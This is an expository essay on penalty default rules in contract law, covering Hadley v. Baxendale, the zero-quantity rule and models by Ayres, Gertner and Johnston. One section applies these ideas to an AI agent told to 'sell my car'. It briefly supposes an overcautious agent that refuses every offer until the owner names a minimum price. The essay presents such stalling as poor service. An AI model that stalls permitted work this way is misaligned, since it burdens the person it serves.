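# Strategic non-disclosure and unformed preferences as limits on information-forcing

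## What is an information-forcing rule, and what does it need in order to work?

An information-forcing rule penalizes silence so that people will disclose what they know. The idea comes from contract law, and legal scholars and economists worked out the theory from the late 1980s onward. Contracts nearly always leave something out, and if the parties later disagree about the missing point, a court has to supply a term. A party that knows in advance it will dislike the court's term has a reason to raise the matter during negotiations. A similar pressure now arises between people and AI systems. Instructions also have gaps, and when a system stops to ask its user to fill one, the user has a reason to answer because the job waits until they do.

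Sometimes the pressure to disclose produces nothing, or an answer that nobody should act on. Speaking may weaken a person's bargaining position or expose something private, or the person may not have made up their mind yet. These failures are easier to understand alongside cases where the pressure works, and contract law has two well-known ones.

### Default rules and penalty defaults

A default rule is a term the law supplies when a contract is silent. The parties may replace it with a term of their own, and lawyers call this "contracting around" the default. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law* that no legal system can do without such rules. If judges refused to enforce any contract with a gap in it, that refusal would itself be a default rule under which the parties owe each other nothing, so lawmakers can only choose what the defaults contain.

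The natural choice for a default is the term most parties would have picked, since that saves them the trouble of writing it down. Craswell calls these defaults "majoritarian". The American rule on missing prices is an example. It comes from the sales part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, which nearly every US state has enacted. Under New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, if a buyer and a seller mean to make a binding sale but say nothing about price, the price is a reasonable one at the time for delivery. The drafters' commentary, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explains that a court should not throw out the deal as too indefinite, because the parties' dominant intention was to have one. But if the parties intend not to be bound until they fix a price, there is no contract until they do. Cohen (1998), in *Implied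 Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law*, considers the price rule a good example of a default in the full sense, because the parties can write their own term, accept the court's, or tell the court to leave the gap alone.

Courts treat a missing quantity very differently. Under the New York State Senate's *Formal Requirements; Statute of Frauds* (2025), a court will not enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more beyond the quantity stated in the record of the deal, so if the record states no quantity, the enforceable quantity is zero. There are exceptions, such as for goods the buyer has already accepted.

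The zero-quantity rule is an example of what the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner named a "penalty default" in 1989. Nobody contracts to buy zero tons of steel, so the rule cannot be a guess at what the parties wanted. A penalty default is set at what at least one party does not want, so that this party will raise the matter and reveal information. Here the information is for the court. A judge can learn the price of steel in a given week from other sales, but has much less evidence of how many tons this buyer wanted, which the parties could have written down in a few seconds.

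Courts do enforce the penalty, as the Michigan Supreme Court did in *MSSC, Inc. v. Airboss Flexible Products Co* (2023). MSSC, which makes car suspensions, had bought parts from Airboss for years under an order labeled "blanket", which lasted for the life of the vehicle program but named no quantity. Airboss began losing money on 6 of the 42 parts, eventually more than $1 million a year by its own account, and announced that it would take no more orders from March 2020. MSSC sued. Two lower courts held that "blanket" was a quantity, if an imprecise one. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed and held that Airboss was free to stop. A phrase such as "all requirements of the buyer" would have bound Airboss to keep supplying, but it would also have committed MSSC to buying.

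### The miller and the carrier

The zero-quantity rule gets the parties to inform a judge. The more famous example, an English case involving a flour mill, is about getting one party to inform the other.

Joseph and Jonah Hadley owned the City Flour Mills in Gloucester. *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History* (Conway-Jones, 2016) recounts that the crankshaft of a steam engine there broke in 1853 and had to go back to the manufacturers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. According to the fuller report of the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the Hadleys paid the carriers Pickford & Co., whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale, £2 4s. to take the shaft. A clerk said that if it arrived by noon it would be in Greenwich the next day. Pickford's neglect delayed it, and by the Hadleys' account the mill stood idle for five days longer than it should have. They claimed £300,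 more than 130 times the carriage fee. Pickford paid £25 into court, and a jury awarded another £25.

In February 1854 the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial because the jury should not have considered the lost profits. Baron Alderson ruled that a party who breaks a contract owes damages for losses that arise in the usual course of things, and also for losses that both parties, when they made the contract, could reasonably have had in mind as the probable result of a breach. If a customer has told the other side about special circumstances, it can recover the special loss that results from them; otherwise it can recover only the ordinary loss. Alderson held that Pickford knew only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that the customers were millers. For all Pickford knew, the mill had a spare shaft, or had stopped for some other reason as well.

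According to the notes in Chicago-Kent College of Law's teaching edition of the Court of Exchequer judgment, Alderson shows only that a mill *might* have had a spare shaft, and then concludes that in the great multitude of cases no profits would be lost. The conclusion does not follow. He argues more convincingly, almost in passing, that if the carriers had known of the special circumstances, the two sides could have agreed special terms about damages, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance.

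Later writers built the standard account of the case on that remark. In this account, a carrier has many customers, most of whom would lose little if a parcel came late. A few would lose a great deal, but the carrier cannot tell which ones. The *Hadley* rule covers ordinary losses, so customers who expect only those have no need to say anything. It does not cover the lost profits of a miller whose whole business has stopped, so he asks the carrier to accept liability for them and pays extra. The carrier then knows to ship his shaft first and can charge a price that reflects the risk. It can also infer that customers who keep quiet probably have little at stake.

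If carriers instead owe every customer full damages by default, the miller has full cover at the ordinary price and no reason to speak. Customers with little to lose do have a reason, and might offer to give up some cover in return for a lower rate. Craswell makes the general point that the choice of default decides which group has an incentive to contract around it, and so who reveals what to whom. Economists call the outcome separating if customers end up on different terms according to what they have at stake, and pooling if they all stay on the same terms and the carrier cannot tell them apart.

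Ayres and Gertner later turned the miller's story into a formal model, and Jason Johnston objected in 1990 that if a miller reveals how much he stands to lose, the carrier may charge him more. Apart from that objection, Craswell is cautious about how much the revealed information helps. A business that handles customers in bulk may be unable to adjust its care or its prices for any one of them, so it couldn't use what it learned about the miller's losses. People may also forget to contract around a penalty default and get stuck with a term chosen because it would not suit them.

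### Four conditions

For the *Hadley* rule to draw the information out of the miller, four things have to be true:

1. He has the answer.
2. He gains more by giving it than by staying silent.
3. He can give it without harm to himself outside the deal.
4. He can put it into words.

The standard account takes all four for granted, which is reasonable for this miller. He knows that his mill has stopped and that he has no spare shaft. He gains by saying so if the extra cover is worth more to him than the extra charge and the bother of negotiating. He also needs to know the rule. Craswell discusses buyers who wrongly believe that the law already gives them generous damages. A miller who believed this would see no reason to disclose his situation, however much he had at stake.

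The Hadleys do not seem to have worried that disclosure would harm them outside the deal. But a miller with nervous creditors might not want the town to hear that his engine was not working, and he might keep quiet even if the carrier's terms were fair.

A penalty for silence does little good if people cannot tell what counts as speaking. They have to use words that the listener will accept and can act on. The Hadleys lost even though, according to the reported facts, their servant told Pickford's clerk that the mill had stopped and the shaft must go immediately. Pickford's lawyers argued that mere notice to a clerk could not impose the duties of a special contract on the carriers, and Alderson's judgment proceeds as if the conversation had never happened. MSSC similarly lost after writing "blanket" where the law required a quantity. The law firm Butzel's *Michigan Supreme Court Dismisses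 Appeal in Case Expected to Clarify Requirements Contract* (2026) reports that Michigan's courts still disagree about how definite a buyer's promise has to be. The appeal that might have settled the question ended in April 2026, when the parties withdrew it days before the hearing.

### From contracts to instructions

Suppose the owner of a ten-year-old hatchback worth about $8,000 tells an AI agent, "Sell my car." The owner is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The agent can write the advertisement, answer messages from buyers and agree a price, but the instruction leaves out a lot about how the owner wants this done.

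The agent can deal with a gap in several ways. It can look up what similar cars sell for and use that figure, much as a court fills in a reasonable price. It can send the owner a clarification request, asking them to fill the gap before it continues. Or it can be cautious and decline every offer until the owner names a minimum. Much like the zero-quantity rule, this last policy gives an owner who wants to sell a reason to supply the missing term. Craswell's point about necessity also applies, because an agent that does nothing when an instruction is incomplete is still following a default.

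The comparison between incomplete contracts and AI alignment comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Designers cannot write everything they want into an AI system's objective, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything. Human contracts work anyway, they argue, because law and culture supply the implied terms. They proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps from the same sources, much as courts supply a reasonable price when a contract omits one. Making the principal state what they want corresponds instead to the zero-quantity rule, and extending that rule to AI is a further step that fits less well.

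The idea fits an agent's clarification requests less well because their burden falls on the person the agent is supposed to serve. A court's penalty falls on a party to a bargain in which each side looks after its own interests, and the court serves neither. If the penalty in *Hadley* works perfectly, nobody ever suffers it, because every miller with a lot at stake speaks up in time (though speaking up has its own drawbacks). An agent's question takes some of the owner's time and attention even when it works perfectly, and if the owner doesn't reply, the delay hurts the owner. A judge can largely accept a careless miller losing his profits if the next miller learns from it, but an agent does its job badly if it leaves its owner's car unsold to teach the owner to give better instructions.

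Some gaps in "sell my car" are nonetheless worth asking about, such as whether a lender still has a claim on the car. That question meets all four conditions: the owner knows the answer, wants the sale to go through, loses nothing by answering, and can answer yes or no.

The lowest price the owner would accept, by contrast, is strategic information, worth most to the owner while it stays secret. Suppose it is $7,000. The owner knows the figure and could easily type it, but a buyer who found it out would have little reason to offer more, and the agent is the one talking to the buyers.

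Buyers also like to ask why a car is for sale. This owner is selling because they recently had a seizure and a doctor advised them not to drive. Again, the owner knows the answer and can state it, but doing so could cause trouble outside the sale if an employer or insurer heard about it.

To decide which offers to accept, the agent also needs to know roughly how much less the owner would take to sell the car by Friday instead of some time next month. The owner has no secret to protect and would be glad to help, but has never thought about it. The preference is unformed, meaning that it is not yet settled when the agent asks. The owner will probably name a figure, perhaps $300, and might well say $900 the next morning.

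## Why would an informed party leave a gap on purpose?

The hatchback's owner could type "$7,000" in a second, and leaves it out only to protect their bargaining position. Before the late 1980s, legal scholars mostly explained gaps in contracts by the effort it takes to fill them. Ayres and Gertner's 1989 article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, added that one side may leave a gap on purpose, and proposed penalty defaults largely to address such gaps.

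The older work left little room for secrets. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, recalls that many economists of law treated contracts much as they had treated accidents. They assumed that everyone who made a given type of contract was alike, worked out the most efficient rule for them, and recommended it to the courts. But if everyone is alike, nobody wants a different term or has anything to reveal. The 1989 account instead assumes that people want different things and know more about themselves than the other side does.

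### Gaps that save money and gaps that keep secrets

Writing a term costs money. Somebody has to think of what might go wrong, negotiate over it, draft the words and perhaps prove in court later that it happened. Suppose it would take $50 of a lawyer's time to settle what happens if a bridge on the delivery route closes. If the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of closing, and the term would save the parties $5,000 if it did, the term is worth only $5 to them in advance. They can sensibly leave it out without either side hiding anything from the other.

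Drafting costs explain only some of the gaps in real contracts. Rasmusen (2001) observes in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* that contracts often omit events that would be easy to prove in court, such as accidents and changes in market prices. A retailer that uses the same form for a thousand consumers can also spread the cost of an extra sentence over all of them.

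Ayres and Gertner's second explanation is that sharing information can both increase the total gain from a deal, which they call the size of the pie, and change how the parties divide it. A party that knows something useful will keep quiet if speaking would make the pie bigger but leave that party with less of it.

In their example, the sale of a sweater yields a total gain of $100, or $140 if one side discloses what it knows. Suppose, to put figures on the split, that the informed side gets $60 of the $100 by staying silent. Disclosure pays only if that side gets more than $60 of the $140, or about 43 percent. If disclosure weakens its position so much that it gets $50, it won't disclose, and neither side gets any of the extra $40.

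The uninformed side would have got $90 instead of $40 in that case, so it could easily afford to pay $20 for the information. But the payment is hard to arrange. The promise to pay must be binding before the informed side discloses its secret, and asking for money already reveals that there is a secret worth paying for.

A gap of this kind is an example of strategic incompleteness. The informed party leaves it because filling it would weaken their bargaining position, even if the missing term were free to write. In another of Ayres and Gertner's examples, a car buyer who explains exactly what they need helps the dealer find a good match, but also shows the dealer how much that match is worth to them. In another, an injured athlete who asks for a term about injuries may reveal the injury.

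In Rasmusen's version, a professional athlete asks for extra health insurance, and the employer deduces, "rightly or wrongly", that the athlete is not feeling well and offers a lower salary. Similarly, if an industrial buyer asks for a guaranteed minimum quantity each month, the seller may conclude that the buyer has no other source of supply and raise the price. Because the deduction may be wrong, even a healthy athlete who simply wants better insurance has to consider how the request will look.

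Ayres and Gertner wanted lawmakers to consider why a contract has a gap before deciding how to fill it. If the parties left out a term to save money, a court should supply the term they would have wanted, because any other term forces them to spend that money writing their own. But if one party left it out to protect a secret, supplying the term both would have wanted rewards that party for keeping quiet.

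They also thought that the penalty should usually fall on the side that knows more. One of their examples is the deposit that a home buyer forfeits by backing out of a purchase. Suppose the contract between the seller and the real estate broker doesn't say which of them keeps it. A court might guess that most people would split the money. But a broker handles many sales and knows that buyers sometimes back out, while someone selling their only house may never have thought about it. If the default gives the whole deposit to the seller, the broker has a reason to bring the matter up, and the seller learns about the risk. If the default favors the broker, only the seller has a reason to object, and the seller may not know about the issue.

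### The miller's choice in numbers

Ayres and Gertner's formal model of *Hadley* has a carrier that decides how much to spend on care, which they call *K*. The more it spends, the lower the probability *q*(*K*) that the shipment goes wrong. If it does go wrong, the customer suffers damages of *D*. The full expected cost of a shipment is therefore

*K* + *q*(*K*) × *D*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. The carrier should keep spending until one more dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. A dollar of care prevents more loss when *D* is large, so a valuable shipment deserves more care than an ordinary one. There are two kinds of miller, high-loss and low-loss, and only the miller knows which kind he is. Carriers compete with each other, so each customer pays what carriers expect his shipment to cost them, including any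 damages.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the article. A low-loss miller loses $100 if his shipment goes wrong, and a high-loss miller loses $1,000. The carrier can take basic care, which costs $5 and leaves a 10 percent risk, or extra care, which costs $40 and leaves a 2 percent risk.

| | Basic care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss miller | $5 + $10 = $15 | $40 + $2 = $42 |
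| High-loss miller | $5 + $100 = $105 | $40 + $20 = $60 |

Low-loss shipments should get basic care and high-loss shipments should get extra care. Getting this right for a high-loss shipment saves $45.

Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier owes a silent customer no more than the ordinary loss of $100, so it takes basic care and charges $15. That suits a low-loss miller, who has nothing to disclose. A high-loss miller who keeps quiet also pays $15, but he has a 10 percent chance of losing another $900 that nobody will repay, so his expected cost is $105. If he speaks, the carrier takes extra care, accepts liability for the full $1,000 and charges $60. He will therefore speak if doing so costs him less than $45. More generally, a high-loss miller contracts around the *Hadley* rule if speaking costs less than the right level of care would save on his shipment. Because he bears the whole cost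 of his silence, he speaks exactly when it is worth it for everyone.

Full liability reverses the incentives. Suppose 5 percent of customers are high-loss millers and everybody keeps quiet. The average customer stands to lose $145, so with basic care the carrier expects to pay $14.50 in damages and charges $19.50. It won't take extra care for everyone, because that would cost $42.90 per shipment. A low-loss miller pays $4.50 more than he would if the carrier knew he was low-loss. A high-loss miller gets full cover for $19.50, instead of the $60 he would pay if he told the truth. Silence saves him $40.50, so he would keep quiet even if speaking were free.

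Speaking would leave the high-loss miller $40.50 worse off, which is the difference between a size-of-the-pie effect and a share-of-the-pie effect. It would cut the true cost of his shipment by $45, because the carrier would take proper care of it. But it would also end a subsidy of $85.50, the gap between the $105 that his shipment really costs with basic care and the $19.50 he pays. The low-loss customers provide that subsidy, at $4.50 each.

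A low-loss miller wants to stop paying the subsidy, and contracts around full liability if speaking costs him less than $4.50. Once all the low-loss millers have done so, the carrier knows that anyone still silent is a high-loss miller and charges him $60. This is a separating outcome, in which the carrier identifies the high-loss millers even though they disclosed nothing. If speaking costs $10, the low-loss millers keep paying the extra $4.50 and everyone stays on the same terms, which is a pooling outcome.

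Whether a customer speaks also depends on what carriers infer from silence. Suppose that carriers under full liability already assume silent customers are high-loss and charge them $60. A low-loss miller will then pay up to $45 to identify himself, so a separating market can last even when the cost of speaking is too high for one to have formed if everyone had started out silent.

Suppose there are 1,000 customers and speaking costs $10. Under the *Hadley* rule, the 50 high-loss millers spend $500 in total on speaking, and better care saves $2,250. If silence instead means full liability, nobody speaks and the $2,250 saving is lost. Lowering the cost of speaking can make matters worse, because people will pay to increase their own share even when doing so reduces the total. If the cost falls to $4, all 950 low-loss millers will speak under full liability, since each escapes a $4.50 subsidy.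 Together they spend $3,800 to bring about the same $2,250 saving, a net loss of $1,550 compared with staying silent.

The *Hadley* rule is not always best. If 80 percent of the customers are high-loss millers, the average loss is $820, so a carrier with full liability will take extra care of every silent customer's shipment and charge $56.40. The high-loss millers get the right care without speaking, and the low-loss millers have a strong reason to speak because each would save $41.40. If speaking costs $10, the 200 low-loss millers spend $2,000 under full liability, while the 800 high-loss millers would spend $8,000 under the *Hadley* rule. A lawmaker therefore needs to know how many customers of each kind there are and how much speaking costs them.

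### Two cautions from Ayres and Gertner

An unfavorable default may be too weak a penalty to make an informed party disclose what it knows. Ayres and Gertner mention retailers who hide their markup, the difference between what they paid for an item and what they charge. A customer who knew the markup would bargain harder, so a retailer may prefer to accept the default rather than reveal the markup.

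Ayres reports that he and Mark Cohen studied car loans from Nissan's finance company and found that 10 percent of borrowers paid a markup of more than $1,600 over the rate the lender had set for their level of risk. A seller who stands to keep $1,600 because a customer doesn't know about the markup will accept a default that costs $500. The law would then have imposed a bad term without getting the seller to disclose anything.

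Forced disclosure can also discourage people from finding things out. A mining company might spend $20,000 surveying ten farms in the hope of finding one with $100,000 worth of ore under it. If the law makes the company tell the farmer about the ore before it buys the land, the farmer will raise the price, perhaps by the full $100,000. The company would then do better to stop surveying, and the ore would stay undiscovered.

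The miller's case doesn't raise this problem, because he paid nothing to learn that his mill had stopped and would have known it under any rule. Penalty defaults are safest with information like this, which people pick up in the course of their own affairs, and more dangerous when someone has to spend money to get the information and can recover it only by keeping the information private for a while.

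### Bad terms when writing is free

In the 1989 model, competition protects the miller who discloses. He pays only the $60 his shipment costs, because he could go to another carrier if one tried to charge him $90. *Strategic contractual inefficiency and the optimal choice of legal rules* (Ayres and Gertner, 1992) considers bargains in which one side has market power and the other has private information. Inefficient terms can survive in these bargains even if contracting costs nothing.

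That result needs explaining, because parties who can write any term for free should be able to agree on one that increases their total gain and divide the extra. Another hypothetical example shows why they may not. Suppose a company without rivals sells a machine that is worth $100 to any buyer. It could add a warranty, which would cost it $10. Of every 100 buyers, 70 are light users, who value the warranty at $20, and 30 are heavy users, who value it at $60. Every buyer values the warranty at more than it costs, so every machine should come with one. But the company cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart.

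The company could sell the machine with a warranty to everybody for $120. Leaving aside the cost of making the machines, that brings in $110 per buyer after paying for the warranty, or $11,000 in total. It can earn more by offering the bare machine for $100 and the machine with a warranty for just under $160. The light users buy the first and the heavy users buy the second, which brings the total to about $11,500. The company has deliberately withheld a good term from the 70 light users. Each of them loses a warranty worth $10 more than it costs to provide, so the combined gain to the company and its buyers falls by $700, even though the company earns $500 more.

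A light user could offer $20 for the warranty, and the company would accept if it could be sure that the offer came from a light user. But a heavy user would make the same offer. At the single price of $120, the machine is worth $40 more to each heavy user than they pay, and they keep that gain only because the company doesn't know how much they would pay. Economists call this gain an informational rent. The company leaves light users without a warranty so that it can take this rent from heavy users.

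A default rule cannot fix this when the parties are free to contract around it. If the law supplies a warranty whenever the contract doesn't mention one, the company writes a disclaimer into the light users' contracts. A mandatory warranty, which the parties could not disclaim, would work here, but in another market it could harm some buyers, who would have to pay for the warranty even though they valued it at less than its cost.

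Small contracting costs also change the outcome. If each departure from the default costs the company $10, disclaimers for 70 light users cost $700, more than the $500 it gains from them. The company leaves the legal warranty in place and sells to everyone at $120, which gives the light users what they want. If each departure costs $5, the disclaimers cost only $350, so the company writes them and the default warranty achieves nothing. A lawmaker choosing the rule would have to know whether the true cost is above or below roughly $7.

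Ayres and Gertner found this sort of sensitivity in their own model. Ayres reports that they identified six legal regimes, some with default rules and some with mandatory ones, each of which would be best for some values of the parties' contracting costs. They said the right choice could depend on "subtle pieces of information that lawmakers are unlikely to know".

This result is awkward for a theory meant to help lawmakers. Ayres recalls that Bruce Ackerman, a fellow law professor, told him that anyone who had read the article should feel free to stop pursuing efficiency. He and Gertner had already argued in the article that other goals would be no easier to pursue, because a lawmaker who cares about fairness, for example, also needs to predict how the parties will respond to each rule. Ayres has also defended such models as "possibility theorems". One clear counterexample is enough to refute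 the assumption, which many people had made, that the best default is always whatever most parties would want.

That defense is reasonable, but the claim it defends is fairly modest. The 1992 model shows that an informed party, or a powerful one facing informed customers, can have a reason to prefer a bad contract. It doesn't show how often this happens, or which rule a court should adopt for machines or for freight. Ayres thinks lawmakers can sometimes tell which problem matters most in a particular setting and act on that, though he calls the disagreement with his critics largely empirical.

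### Silence as a signal

In the *Hadley* model, the high-loss miller keeps quiet under full liability so that the carrier will take him for an ordinary customer. A gap can also convey information. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, models a principal who hires an agent and knows something the agent does not. She shows that when contracting is costly, the principal may leave out a term to signal what type of principal it is.

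Suppose a firm is hiring a manager and could add a clause that cuts the manager's pay if sales collapse. The clause is worth a lot to a firm that fears a collapse, but a firm that expects steady sales gives up very little by leaving it out. A manager who sees no such clause therefore has some reason to think that the firm is sound. If the manager could inspect the firm's order book, the firm would not need to signal its confidence by omitting the clause, and even a confident firm might decide that the clause was worth the cost of drafting.

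Spier proves the general result that contracts are more incomplete under asymmetric information than under full information. This holds whether the cost comes from drafting a term in advance or from enforcing it or verifying the facts afterwards. Strategic motives can therefore add to the effect of drafting costs, because a clause that is worth writing when both sides have the same information may be left out when one side worries about how proposing it will look.

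The healthy athlete is in a similar position. A healthy athlete has less to lose than an injured one by going without the extra insurance, so leaving it out can be a way to look fit. An injured athlete may then do the same to avoid standing out. If enough injured athletes do this, the employer can no longer infer anything from the gap, and the athletes who most need the insurance go without it.

Parties may also leave out a clause because contracts are hard to read, Rasmusen argues, even when neither is hiding or signaling anything about itself. In his model, one side proposes an extra clause that may help both sides or only the proposer. The other side can accept it, reject it, or read it carefully enough to find out which. Because careful reading takes effort, the other side may reject a complicated clause outright even when it would have helped them, and people who expect this will not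 bother to propose one.

In one of his examples, Mr. Smith has just sold a load of lumber to Mr. Jones and offers to deliver it for another $50. Hiring someone else might cost Jones $30, or it might cost $80. Jones can decide without knowing anything about Smith's costs or motives, but he has to find out what delivery is worth to him, which takes some effort. If he doesn't make that effort, delivery stays out of the contract.

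This gap looks much like the athlete's from the outside, since both finished contracts lack a term that might have helped both sides. But if Jones turns the offer down, Smith loses only the effort of making it, whereas the athlete's request can lower the salary offer even if the employer refuses the insurance.

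## Why might a penalty fail to make that party speak?

In Ayres and Gertner's model, competition protects the high-loss miller, who pays only $60 after telling the carrier about his potential loss. A carrier without competitors could charge him much more, because it would know that a failed shipment would cost him $1,000 and therefore roughly what he would pay to avoid one.

Johnston bases his objection in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) on the observation that people who haggle over a price usually try to look as if they could do without the deal. A shipper (the customer who sends the cargo) wants the carrier to think the delivery isn't worth much to her. Under the *Hadley* rule, she can get full cover only by admitting that it is worth a lot.

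The carrier also has a reason to hide its risk of failure. To win the job, it wants the shipper to believe that her cargo will almost certainly arrive, but she won't pay much to insure against a failure she doesn't expect. To sell her extra cover, the carrier has to suggest that it might fail, and she may then take her cargo elsewhere.

Johnston credits Louis Wolcher with making a similar point about the shipper a year earlier, in *Price Discrimination and Inefficient Risk Allocation Under the Rule of Hadley v. Baxendale*. Wolcher's analysis largely stops once the shipper decides to keep quiet. Johnston also asks whether the shipper could request more cover without explaining why, or whether the carrier could offer it unasked. Eric Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, treats the two articles as a separate branch of the *Hadley* literature, in which the party without the private information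 has market power.

Johnston changes that assumption. Ayres and Gertner, like Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, assumed identical carriers that take the market price as given. Such a carrier wants to know a shipper's loss only to decide how much care to take. Johnston calls this "a far cry from what is colloquially called 'bargaining.'"

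### A shipper with $1,100 at stake

Johnston's basic model has one carrier and one shipper. The carrier names a price, and the shipper accepts or refuses it. She knows what a successful delivery is worth to her, which is also what she loses if it fails. The carrier knows only the range of possible values. Carrying the cargo costs the carrier nothing, a fixed share of deliveries fail whatever the carrier does, and neither side minds risk. Johnston doesn't assign specific numbers to the range. In the figures here, shippers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $1,200, and half of all deliveries fail.

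Suppose first that the default caps the carrier's liability at $600, the average value. The carrier's most profitable price is then $600. Half the shippers accept, those with at least $600 at stake. The carrier expects to pay each of them $300 in damages, since half the deliveries fail, so it earns $300 per sale, or $150 averaged over all shippers. If it charged $650, it would earn $350 per sale, but only shippers with at least $700 at stake would buy, and the average over all shippers would fall to about $146.

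A shipper with $1,100 at stake has the full $1,100 half the time, when her cargo arrives, and collects $600 in damages the other half. That averages $850, so after paying the $600 price she is $250 better off than if she hadn't shipped, and this gain is her informational rent.

If she tells the carrier about the $1,100 and it believes her, it will offer her only full cover, at a price of $1,100. She would then be sure of $1,100 whether or not the cargo arrived, but would pay all of it to the carrier.

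| | Shipper's gain | Carrier's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, buys capped cover for $600 | $250 | $300 | $550 |
| Reveals her value, buys full cover for $1,100 | $0 | $550 | $550 |

The penalty for silence costs her $250 on average, because $500 of her loss goes uncompensated if the delivery fails. It cuts her gain from $500, which she would get with full cover at the $600 price, to $250 with capped cover. She still does better by staying silent, because she gains nothing if she speaks.

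She could instead ask for a higher cap without saying how much she stands to lose. Suppose the carrier offers to raise the cap from $600 to $1,000 for an extra $150. She would accept, because an even chance of another $400 is worth $200 to her. But the carrier would then pay an extra $200 in damages on average, so it would lose $50. A shipper with $800 at stake would turn the offer down, because damages never exceed the actual loss and the higher cap is therefore worth only $100 to her.

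The same thing happens at any price. Shippers pay for the higher cap only if they expect to get back more than they pay, and every dollar they get back comes from the carrier. As Johnston puts it, "What is good for a shipper is bad for the carrier." The higher cap doesn't attract new customers either, because anyone willing to pay for it would already have bought the ordinary contract. So no higher cap would be preferred by both sides.

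### Bargaining down from full cover

Johnston contrasts the cap with a default under which the carrier owes the shipper's whole loss. He calls this unlimited liability, although the carrier knows that the loss can't exceed $1,200. This default is closer to the rule that American courts now apply and attribute to *Hadley*. That rule makes a party in breach liable for any loss it had reason to foresee, even if it never agreed to bear that loss.

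The carrier's best price is now $800. A shipper with full cover receives her full value through either delivery or damages, so she buys if that value is at least $800. The third of shippers who buy have $1,000 at stake on average, so the carrier expects to pay $500 in damages per sale and keeps $300. Averaged over all shippers, it earns $100 per shipper.

If the carrier also offers the $600 contract with the $600 cap, it makes more. Take twelve shippers whose values are spread evenly over the range:

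| Amount at stake | Shippers | Full cover only | Capped contract added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $600 | 6 | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| $600 to $800 | 2 | Don't buy | Buy capped; carrier earns $300 each |
| $800 to $1,000 | 2 | Buy full; carrier earns $350 each | Buy capped; carrier earns $300 each |
| $1,000 to $1,200 | 2 | Buy full; carrier earns $250 each | Buy full; carrier earns $250 each |
| Carrier's total | 12 | $1,200 | $1,700 |

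The carrier earns $50 less from each of the two shippers who switch to the cheaper contract, and $300 from each of two shippers who previously bought nothing. Its average earnings per shipper rise from $100 to about $142. Half the shippers still send nothing, even though the carrier could carry their cargo at no cost.

The carrier knows that some shippers who say they won't buy unless they get a cheaper contract are bluffing, but it still gains by agreeing because others really would leave. A shipper who says she won't buy without more cover at a higher price must be bluffing, because anyone who would buy that contract would also buy the capped one. Johnston therefore expects parties to bargain down from a generous default more easily than up from a stingy one.

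His conclusion about which default is better is less secure. The carrier would earn even more by selling only the capped contract, which brings in $150 per shipper. If it can do this, both defaults lead to the same contract at the same price, and the shipper with $1,100 at stake stays silent under both. The model is therefore more convincing as an explanation of her silence than as an argument for unlimited liability.

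### Care and reliability

The basic model leaves out the main reason for wanting the shipper's information, which is that the carrier could take better care of valuable cargo. If the carrier can't do that, it can use the information only to charge her more. Johnston accepts that disclosure can make both sides better off when the carrier can adjust its care.

Adding one option to the example shows how much this changes. Suppose the carrier can spend $200 on extra care, which cuts the failure rate from 50 to 20 percent. Under the $600 cap, the care isn't worth buying because it reduces expected damages by only $180. If the carrier owes the full $1,100, the care reduces them by $330. The carrier can then offer full cover for $800 alongside the capped contract. The shipper with $1,100 at stake chooses full cover because she gains $300 instead of $250. The carrier pays $200 for care and expects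 to pay $220 in damages, so it earns $380 from her instead of $300.

With these numbers she contracts around the cap, and by choosing the more expensive contract, she reveals that she has more than $1,000 at stake. The carrier must commit to the $800 price before she chooses. If it could set a new price after she showed interest, she would keep quiet again. So the basic model's result doesn't hold if care matters enough and the carrier sticks to its advertised prices.

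Johnston recovers part of his result by assuming that the carrier also has private information. It knows how often it fails, while the shipper can only guess. If she thinks it fails 10 percent of the time, the capped contract is worth $1,050 to her before she pays the price, and cover for the remaining $500 of her loss is worth another $50. If she thinks it fails half the time, those figures are $850 and $250. The carrier can therefore persuade her to pay $200 more for the extra cover only by making the capped contract seem worth $200 less. Under an unlimited default, the carrier has no such conflict, because information about its reliability also gives shippers a reason to choose the cheaper capped contract.

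Johnston worries that such a carrier may convince the shipper that it is too unreliable to use at any level of liability. But he notes in his appendix that a shipper with full cover doesn't need to know how often the carrier fails, since she gets her whole value either way. A reliable carrier can also advertise its reliability through the price of its cover. If it fails only 2 percent of the time, the extra $500 of cover costs it $10, so it can offer that cover at a low price that a carrier that fails half the time can't match. The dilemma seems most serious when the shipper doubts that she will be paid, or when damages in practice fall short of her loss.

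### Competition between good and bad carriers

Johnston also sketches, without a formal proof, a market in which competing carriers differ in reliability and shippers can judge them only by price. In his hypothetical example, a careful carrier spends $35 per shipment and fails 2 percent of the time, while a cheap one spends nothing and fails 10 percent of the time. Shippers stand to lose either $100 or $1,000.

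If the default caps liability at $100, each shipment costs the careful carrier $37 and the cheap one $10, including expected damages. The careful carrier has to charge more, and shippers can take its higher price as a sign of reliability. A shipper with $1,000 at stake has $900 uncovered, so a failure rate eight percentage points lower is worth $72 to her. She pays the careful carrier's price and never asks for a different liability term.

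Under unlimited liability, the cost advantage can reverse. If 40 percent of shippers have $1,000 at stake, the average loss is $460. A shipment then costs the careful carrier $44.20 on average and the cheap carrier $46. The cheap carrier can stay in business by offering a capped contract to shippers with little at stake. That offer reveals what kind of carrier it is and what kind of shippers it serves.

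Johnston uses this example to argue that a generous default encourages parties to contract around it and a limited one doesn't. That may be true, but the example also makes silence under the cap look fairly harmless. The outcome there is already separating, because high-loss shippers choose the careful carrier and low-loss shippers choose the cheap one. Valuable cargo therefore gets better care even though nobody has changed the default term.

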